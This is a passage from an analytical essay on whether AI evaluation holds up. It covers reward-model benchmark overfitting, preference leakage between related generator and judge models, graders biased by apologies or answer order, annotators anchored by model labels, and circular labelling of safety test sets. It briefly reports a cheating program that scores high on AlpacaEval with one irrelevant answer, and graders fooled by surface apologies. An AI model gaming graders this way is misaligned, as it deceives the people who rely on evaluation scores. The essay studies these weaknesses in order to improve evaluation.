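Liu and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose a training objective, which ties these models more directly to the benchmark. They compared eight objectives and judged the standard one best, at 93.8 against 93.7 for the runner-up. With further filtering of the training data they reached 96.8, but they did not release those models, partly because they could not tell whether the scores reflected overfitting or a better training signal.

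### New prompts and two kinds of downstream test

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% were unreleased questions from real chatbot users, and the researchers checked that none of the prompts overlapped with 20 common tests of finished chatbots. Most items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on them.

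Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the second benchmark than on the first. Much of this drop may be due to causes other than overfitting. The new questions are harder, and a reward model that orders 93% of pairs correctly would pick the right answer out of four only 80% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Scores on the new prompts support the finding about overlap, since the larger Skywork model scored 75.8 before the cleaning and 75.3 after it.

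Malik and colleagues found a different hint of overfitting. Scores on the two benchmarks were less closely correlated for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which may mean that other developers had tuned theirs to the first version. But the correlation could also be weaker because the leading outside models have similar scores on that version.

The new benchmark predicted performance in best-of-n selection well. The researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from one chatbot on seven tests, including maths, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores correlated 0.87 with the average result. The reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise correlations. The researchers used a weak chatbot because a stronger one's answers were too often all correct.

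Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. The researchers trained one chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the chatbot's own lineage, with similar training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the same lineage, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
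| Three built on Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three poor ones from the chatbot's own lineage | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the chatbot by 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.72, but without the three poor ones it is about −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but among the decent ones, those with higher scores tended to improve the chatbot less. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in lineage and training prompts, and report a similar pattern for other benchmarks.

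These PPO results may also be better than ordinary training would produce, because the researchers report the best checkpoint (saved version of the chatbot) from each set of runs. If a chatbot improved and then got worse, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the table would show only its best result.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and the quality of the chatbots trained with them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds a negative correlation for RewardBench 2 as well, but accuracy on prompts from the training set better predicted how much the trained models improved.

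*R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with similar benchmark scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, each to train a smaller Qwen3 chatbot. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests, the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the other chatbot's average score collapsed. Lineage may again partly explain the difference, since Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the chatbots.

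In robotics, *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how well a simulated robot learns from it. The paper measures accuracy on held-out recordings, with the correct rewards supplied by the simulator. Together with the better predictions from training-set prompts, this suggests that accuracy best predicts training results when the test items resemble what the reward model will score during training.

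### Good agreement and poor choices

A judge can also agree well with reference scores across many prompts but be poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice.

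Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. When a prompt is hard, all four answers tend to be poor, and both the judge and the reference score them low. This raises the correlation but doesn't help choose among the four. After Landesberg removed each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. It captured 61% of the possible improvement when it compared answers directly in pairs, and 21% when it scored the answers in those pairs separately. Direct comparison did not help in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget.

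Benchmarks like RewardBench compare answers to the same prompt, so they avoid the first problem, but easy comparisons can still inflate their scores. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers.

Landesberg's results also show how tuning can make a previously reliable ranking of judges unreliable. Five judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts. Ranking them by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by usefulness for selection, from Llama 3.3 70B (correlation 0.31, 19% of the possible improvement captured) to GPT-5.2 (0.87, 69%). Landesberg then calibrated each judge to the reference by stretching and compressing its scale without reordering its scores. On average, this raised the overall correlation by about 23%, but the judges made practically the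 same choices as before, and the share of improvement they captured fell by 0.3 points.

The reference scores came from an earlier project, and Landesberg treats them as proxies for quality. If a language model related to GPT-5.2 produced them, GPT-5.2's lead as a judge could partly come from preferences the two models share. Landesberg tested only selection, not reinforcement learning.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies models that describe images, found that benchmark accuracy did not predict improvement even in best-of-n selection. Two scorers with accuracies of 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark differed by more than six points on separate tests of hallucination and reasoning. How much a scorer helped depended on the answers it had to choose from. If the generator's most common answer is usually right, a simple vote already finds it, and the scorer can add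 little.

### Preference leakage

Shared preferences can also inflate a chatbot's results when one language model writes its training data and a related one judges it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three kinds of relatedness between the data generator and the judge:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.
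- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a student model, with no prior instruction training, on each set of answers. All three language models then judged the students against each other on two benchmarks with 1,305 questions in total.

Li and colleagues measure the bias by calculating how far a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates from the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage for the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other teacher, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

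For students built on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With a larger student model, Qwen 2.5 14B, the scores were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%, in the same order. The score only detects differences between the two judges, so the values near zero do not prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair. If they have similar preferences, each may favour both students.

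The researchers tested other kinds of relatedness on the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with the Mistral student.

| Generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of the student's answers instead of writing answers for it to imitate. Choosing between pairs is closer to how developers label data for reward models, so the headline figure probably overstates the bias from that kind of labelling.

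Style seems to explain part of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified with 82% accuracy which of the three students had written an answer. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The main experiment did not compare the judges' choices with human preferences, so it cannot show which judge was right. Li and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4 on pairs that people had judged, in which one answer came from a "student" model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 chose the student's answer when people preferred the other one more often than it made the opposite error, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 percentage points. Since GPT-4 was the only judge in this test, the difference could partly reflect GPT-4 favoring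 some other feature of the student's answers.

Relatedness does not always give such an advantage. *PADMÉ* (2026) checks three evaluators that had helped produce a benchmark for AI agents. One was 9.1 points more accurate on its own work than on other agents' work, while the other two were 0.6 and 15.7 points less accurate on their own. These gaps mostly followed differences in item difficulty, which could also hide a modest bias.

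### What measures the improvement

A developer may reply that coupling is harmless if the finished chatbot is better. The PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues support this. Reward models from the chatbot's own lineage trained it much better than reward models from other lineages that scored higher on the benchmark, even though the researchers also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the model they were built on. The gains were real, because the final tests included tasks such as maths problems, where the style of an answer doesn't affect whether it is correct.

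The reply is much weaker when another reward model or a chatbot measures the improvement. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that studies linking reward accuracy to downstream results often rely on indirect measures, including generic language-model judges. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for example, two public reward models grade the selected answers. Even the evidence against benchmarks can depend on such measures. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* measures gains with the reward model ArmoRM, then again with a later Skywork model and a GPT judge. The Skywork check may not be fully independent, because ArmoRM labelled nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to train the original Skywork models.

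People can supply a better criterion, but this takes more work. For *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese benchmark, annotators scored 32 answers to each of 87 new prompts, about 2,800 in all. *Cheems* then compared how well different benchmarks predicted the best-of-32 results of 26 reward models. Versions of its benchmark labelled by GPT-4o predicted less well than the human-labelled version. *Cheems* also used two other downstream tests judged by GPT-4o, which should have favoured GPT-4o's own labels.

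None of these studies isolates the effect of tuning a reward model to a benchmark. Researchers could do this by building two reward models with each of 15 methods, choosing one's settings by its RewardBench 2 score and the other's by its accuracy on fresh human-labelled pairs of the chatbot's own answers. They would then train the same chatbot with each of the 30 reward models and save checkpoints at several fixed KL distances. Readers would compare each trained chatbot's answers with the original's, without knowing which version wrote which answer. The chatbots would also be scored on tests with known answers, as a second criterion.

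If a point gained by tuning to the benchmark improves the chatbot as much as a one-point difference between untuned methods does, the benchmark's ranking still holds after tuning. If the tuned versions score higher but readers like their chatbots no better, the extra points measure only fit to the benchmark. Estimating how often readers prefer a chatbot to within 5 percentage points would take about 400 comparisons, or 12,000 for all 30 chatbots with one checkpoint each. Even if all 30 results were independent, an observed correlation of 0.5 between benchmark score and reader preference would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73.

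## Automated graders: are human labels an independent check?

The experiments proposed above for toxicity classifiers and reward models both end with a check by human readers. Developers of automated graders usually end with one too, comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels. This check is independent only if the labels played no part in building the grader and the grader played no part in producing the labels. Developers often break one of these conditions, and sometimes both.

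### How developers build a grader

A developer puts a rubric, such as "the answer must not reveal a patient's name", into a language model's prompt. People label a few dozen outputs. The developer runs the grader on the same outputs, reads the cases where it disagrees with the people, rewords the prompt or moves the threshold, and tries again. Once the agreement looks good enough, the developer reports it. The labels become tuning data after the first revision, so the final figure mainly measures how well the developer fitted the grader to them.

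*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a program that implements most of this loop. GPT-4 proposes yes-or-no criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several candidate checks for each one. Some checks are short programs and others are prompts for a language model. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches these marks. It then reports how well the chosen checks match the same marks, so the marks are used both to select the checks and to grade them. EvalGen also uses the candidates' results to decide which outputs the user sees, so the marks do not come from a random sample.

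A report card like this can be badly wrong when it is based on few marks. Some people who tried EvalGen stopped after marking ten outputs. Suppose three of the ten are bad, and each of five candidate checks has an even chance of catching any one of them. If the candidates' errors are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one catches all three, and the report card would then show it catching every bad output when its true rate is half.

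Shankar and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which two of them graded every output from two programs but gave EvalGen only 16 of the grades for each. One program extracted information from 84 conversations between doctors and patients and was supposed to leave out personal details. The chosen checks caught a third of its bad outputs and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones. The other program wrote 100 product descriptions, and the checks caught 73% of the bad ones and wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones.

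### When people see the grader's answer first

Many teams save time by having people review a model's labels instead of labeling from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how this affects the labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations.

The main texts were 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about community resources and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators did thematic coding rather than safety labelling, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group saw no suggestions. Three groups saw GPT-4's labels, one as plain text, one as text with a note that they came from AI, and one already highlighted on the form.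 Another group saw labels from Llama 3.1 70B as plain text.

The researchers then treated the human labels as correct and calculated each model's average F1 across the themes. The assisted labels in this comparison came from the groups that saw plain-text suggestions.

| Labels treated as correct | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| From people who saw no suggestions | .47 | .44 |
| From people who saw that model's suggestions | .79 | .79 |

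The models' labels were the same in both rows. The control group's majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels, while the majorities in the groups that saw those labels agreed with between 81% and 87%. The note about AI made little difference. People did not seem to be rushing. They failed the comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without, and spent longer on each excerpt, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

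The effect varied by theme. GPT-4's F1 rose from .20 to .76 for "health education and support" but stayed at .81 for discussion of a post-pandemic future. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. The control group found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, and the group that saw GPT-4's plain-text suggestions found 19.

Some of the rise from .47 to .79 may be real improvement in the labels. Checking 20 themes for every excerpt is tedious, and a suggestion can remind people of one they overlooked. The unassisted labels were also noisy, since annotators agreed only weakly or moderately on this task. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (F1 .62) than either matched the control group, which could mean that both labeled the excerpts well or that both made the same mistakes. Without a separate set of expert labels, nobody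 can tell how much of the .32 increase is contamination. But the .79 is not an independent measure of GPT-4's performance, because GPT-4 helped produce the labels used to calculate it.

The effect may be smaller for safety graders, because annotators are easier to sway when choosing among twenty overlapping themes than when judging a plain request for bomb-making instructions. But the experiment shows that agreement among reviewers is poor evidence of independence. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators confirmed was 8% without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted those labels.

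### Standards that change during grading

Even people who never see a grader's verdicts may change their standards as they label. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, most of them on a program that picks out up to three well-known names from a tweet. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for this process, in which people work out the criteria they need for grading as they grade.

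Drift can improve a standard, as when teachers revise a marking scheme after reading the first few essays. It becomes a problem for validation when the grader influences the revisions. Suppose a grader and a reviewer disagree on 30 of 200 answers. The reviewer rereads those 30 and decides that the grader was right about 12. Agreement rises from 85% to 91%, although the grader has not changed. Rereading only the disagreements can never lower the figure. If the reviewer also reread the other 170 answers and changed 10 of those labels, agreement would be 86%.

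Shankar and colleagues doubt that grading criteria ever settle completely, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. Their study gave nine people at most 40 minutes each, so it cannot show whether the criteria would settle after a week of grading. A team can still stop revising its rubric, then collect new outputs and label them under that version. If the rubric changes again, those labels are no longer a valid test of it.

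### A ranking chosen partly for its match with human votes

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, from 2024, is a milder example of tuning towards human judgement. The original AlpacaEval had GPT-4 Turbo compare a chatbot's and a baseline model's answers to 805 instructions. Longer answers tended to win. The baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, beat its own standard answers in 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and in 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

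*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrected this with a logistic regression that predicts the grader's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length difference to zero estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. After the correction, the baseline model's win rate under the same two instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

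The main result was a rise in rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Dubois and colleagues fitted the regression to GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, without using any Arena votes. However, they set out to approximate Arena's ranking, and correlation with it was one of the measures they used to compare ways of correcting for length. The two alternatives reached 0.95 and 0.96, and one of these was the best of several formulas they had tried. They also preferred the regression because it was easier to interpret and better justified in theory.

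Choosing among so few methods probably inflated the 0.98 only slightly. The gain over 0.94 is less certain, with a p-value of 0.07. The smaller effect of verbosity is better evidence for the correction because it does not depend on Arena.

A high correlation is also weak evidence of how well the grader judges models built to exploit it. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a program giving the same irrelevant answer to every instruction reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The 0.98 correlation was measured on ordinary chatbots, for which the grader's preferences and the voters' happened to produce similar rankings.

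The human votes needed a similar correction. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Arena, which runs the voting site, found that length was the strongest stylistic influence on people's choices. It calls the analysis observational, since longer answers may also be better. A grader could therefore match the raw votes partly by sharing the voters' bias towards length. Arena now has a ranking method that controls for style, so the old correlation of 0.98 was measured against a ranking that Arena has revised. Researchers have since tested more directly which features change a safety grader's verdict.

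### Safety graders and superficial features

A bad grader can agree with careful, blind human labels if a superficial feature correlates with safety in the test set. If 80% of the safe answers begin with an apology, a grader that only checks for apologies will often agree with the labels.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models from 2023 and 2024 as safety graders, using answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and three other kinds of harm. In one test, they added an apologetic refusal to the start of an answer, left the rest unchanged, and asked each grader which version was safer. The right verdict was a tie, because the harmful text was still there. In a more realistic test, they had the graders compare answers from two chatbots and measured how much the win rate changed when they added the apology to one chatbot's answers or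 swapped the order of the two answers.

| Grader | Net preference for the copy with an apology | Shift in win rate from an apology | Shift in win rate from position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

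All figures are in percentage points, and a negative figure for position means the grader favoured the second answer. The effects in the first column look larger than they would be in practice, because even a slight preference can decide a comparison between nearly identical texts. The shifts in win rate are more useful, and a shift of 10 or 15 points could easily reverse the result of a comparison between two chatbots. Longer wording had almost no effect in the realistic test, so the length bias found in AlpacaEval does not appear in every kind of grading.

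The graders agreed with trained human annotators on 62% to 71% of comparisons. Larger models agreed more often, but graders with higher agreement were not consistently better at ignoring the superficial features. Evaluations therefore need both measures, as with the intervention tests described earlier. The annotators had a detailed rubric that the graders did not get, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both researchers work at Cohere, which makes Command R and Command R Plus, so a replication by another team would be useful.

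A jury of three graders with opposite biases did better than most single graders, but apologies in the answers and the order of the answers still affected its judgments. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant picked the three after seeing how every grader performed on these tests, then tested the jury on the same data, so some of its advantage may come from that reuse.

### Disagreement about what counts as safe

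A deeper problem arises when the members of a jury apply different definitions of safety. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models grade the same chatbot answers in six languages. One set of 300 answers gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made automated decisions about people. Another set of 56 dealt with violence, self-harm and other overt dangers. The table gives the range of agreement between graders across the languages.

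| Question | Measure | Advice and automated decisions | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | Krippendorff's alpha | −0.04 to −0.01 | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| | Raw agreement | 74% to 79% | 90% to 92% |
| Does it refuse? | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| | Raw agreement | 99% to 100% | 95% to 97% |

Alpha can be near zero even when raw agreement is 75%, because most graders called nearly every advice answer safe and so would often have agreed by chance. The main exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. If one of the six graders rejects an answer that the other five accept, only 10 of the 15 pairs agree, so one strict grader could lower raw agreement to 67% even if the other five never differed. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from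 one policy question that the instructions left open.

GPT-4o-mini, which wrote all the answers, gave the same safety verdict on every advice answer in every language. That verdict was evidently "safe", since Haiku was the only grader to reject most of the advice answers. This could be the preference leakage described earlier, or GPT-4o-mini may be lenient about advice.

Translating an answer sometimes changed its verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but passed the English original, which lacked the same warning. Machine translation errors may explain some of these cases. The French and Farsi figures for advice are identical on all six criteria, probably because of a copying error, so the published comparison between languages needs checking. The study has no human labels, so it shows where graders disagree but not which grader is right.

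*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) found large differences between three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, when they graded 3,000 chatbot messages about mental health, companionship and coaching. Claude judged that the chatbot had failed in 30.8% of the messages that involved a crisis, and Gemini in 9.7%. The three graders agreed well on whether a crisis was present (alpha of about 0.80) but poorly on empathy (0.24). As in Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety score can depend heavily on which grader a team chooses.

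### A jury that labelled the test set

*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label data for a Chinese safety classifier. Four models voted on whether each prompt was safe, and a fifth broke ties. These models labelled all 51,745 prompts in the test set and about 121,000 training prompts from the same sources. The other 284,000 or so training prompts came from two existing datasets. About 98% of the test prompts were written or rewritten by machine, and only 1,184 were original user messages.

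The researchers found no duplicates between the training and test sets, so memorised prompts cannot explain good results, though errors the classifier shares with the jury still could. Several other teams' benchmarks provide a check. The table gives F1 scores for the largest version of CHILLGuard and two rivals of the same size.

| Benchmark | CHILLGuard | Qwen3Guard (strict) | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
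| CHILLGuard's own test set | 89.8 | 77.4 | 44.5 |
| PolyGuard, prompts | 84.8 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 80.3 | 73.1 | 77.1 |
| ChineseSafe, prompts | 77.4 | 59.8 | 59.0 |
| SafetyPrompts, prompts | 73.4 | 58.5 | 60.3 |
| Do-Not-Answer, prompts | 56.5 | 27.2 | 16.2 |
| BeaverTails, answers | 79.7 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| PolyGuard, answers | 69.5 | 55.0 | 74.9 |
| RTP-LX, answers | 88.3 | 43.0 | 96.4 |

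CHILLGuard averages 74.5 on the five outside sets of prompts, about 15 points below its score on its own test set. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, in their share of harmful prompts and in how they define harm, so the drop does not measure inflation in the score. A better guide is CHILLGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard, which is 12.3 points on CHILLGuard's own test set and averages 14.7 points on the outside prompts, so circular labels do not explain it. The PolyGuard result is weaker evidence than the others because PolyGuard also supplied much of the training data. Llama Guard 3 does better than CHILLGuard on average on chatbots' answers.

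The jury's labels were also useful for training other classifiers. Five rivals retrained on CHILLGuard's data all improved on both ChineseSafe and SafetyPrompts, by 4 to 24 points.

Three trained annotators checked the jury on 1,000 prompts drawn from the whole collection, and their consensus matched its labels on 86.4%. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the jury approaches the reliability of human experts. But the annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.888. If that refers to safe-or-unsafe verdicts, they agreed on about 94% or 95% of prompts, so the jury was clearly less reliable than they were. Yu and colleagues state that the annotators did not see one another's judgements, but do not say whether they saw the jury's.

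The 86.4% also implies that CHILLGuard has learned some of the jury's mistakes. With 48% of the test prompts labelled unsafe, an F1 of 89.8 means that CHILLGuard agreed with the jury on at least 89% of all test prompts. If the jury is right on only 86.4% of them, CHILLGuard must repeat the jury's mistakes on at least 2.5%, or some 1,300 prompts. This minimum is rough, since the 86.4% has a margin of error of about 2 points and covers training prompts too. By the error limits given earlier, CHILLGuard's accuracy against the annotators' standard could be from about 75% to 97%. Scoring it directly against the human labels for the sampled test prompts would narrow that range.

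### Trained experts and written policies

Experts with a written policy might give labels that a grader cannot sway as easily as crowdworkers' labels. Schroeder and colleagues say that experts may be less influenced by suggestions, but they did not test any. Training does seem to make labels more consistent. CHILLGuard's annotators, who had experience in content compliance, studied edge cases and rules for resolving them before they began. They agreed with each other far more than the crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment did, though the tasks were very different.

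Expertise did not protect the two cardiologists in Kohn and colleagues' heart-failure example. Experts can also help design the instrument that they later judge. Keeman and Keeman built a grader for conversations about mental health by choosing, for each measure, reference scores that fitted the ratings of one psychologist, who had helped design the rubric. They then trained a small model on those scores. The trained model's agreement with the corrected scores on whether a crisis was present rose from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.82. Keeman and Keeman state that their grader is more faithful than any single leading model "by construction" of its target, and that validation by several raters is still under way.

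A written policy would probably settle some of the disagreements between graders. It could state, for instance, whether a chatbot may estimate a person's credit score, and whether the estimate needs a warning. It would also make criteria drift easier to see, because a team could compare dated versions. But people can read the same rule differently. Two participants in the EvalGen study both wanted no hashtags in the output. One wanted the program to ignore any name that appeared as a hashtag, while the other only wanted it to drop the # sign.

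Trained experts and a clear policy help make labels more accurate, but the labels are not independent if the experts have seen the grader's verdicts or the team has rewritten the policy to fit those verdicts. Teams still need the blind-labelling procedure described earlier, which costs little once they have hired the experts.

### An experiment on the human check

To test whether experts or policies reduce the grader's influence, a team could collect 1,000 new chatbot answers, half about overt harm and half giving regulated advice. Two groups of crowdworkers and two groups of trained reviewers would label them under the same fixed policy, and one group of each kind would see the grader's verdicts. With three people per answer in each group, this takes 12,000 judgements. Repeating the test with a one-sentence definition of harm instead of the policy would double the work but separate the effect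 of the policy from the effect of training.

The groups that see verdicts should be warned that some are wrong, then shown the reverse of the grader's verdict on 200 randomly chosen answers. This addresses the question Schroeder and colleagues' experiment leaves open. If people reject most of the reversed verdicts that conflict with the blind labels, but accept correct verdicts on answers the blind groups often misjudged, the verdicts help them notice things they would otherwise miss. If they accept the reversed verdicts nearly as often as the real ones, they are mostly following the grader.

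The other 800 answers would show how much the grader's measured agreement rises when people see its verdicts. If the blind and assisted labels differ on 15% of answers, the experiment would measure that rise to within about 2.7 points. If the rise were close to zero among trained reviewers, a team could let experts review a grader's verdicts and still use the experts' labels to validate the grader, but it couldn't if the rise were ten points.

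Criteria drift needs a separate comparison, and the team must keep the first version of both the grader and the labelling policy to make it. After tuning, two blind panels would label the same new answers, one under the first policy and the other under the last. The team would then compare the first grader's output with both sets of labels. If the grader agrees better with the labels made under the last policy, the standard has moved towards the grader, and that gain in agreement should not be counted as an improvement in the grader.
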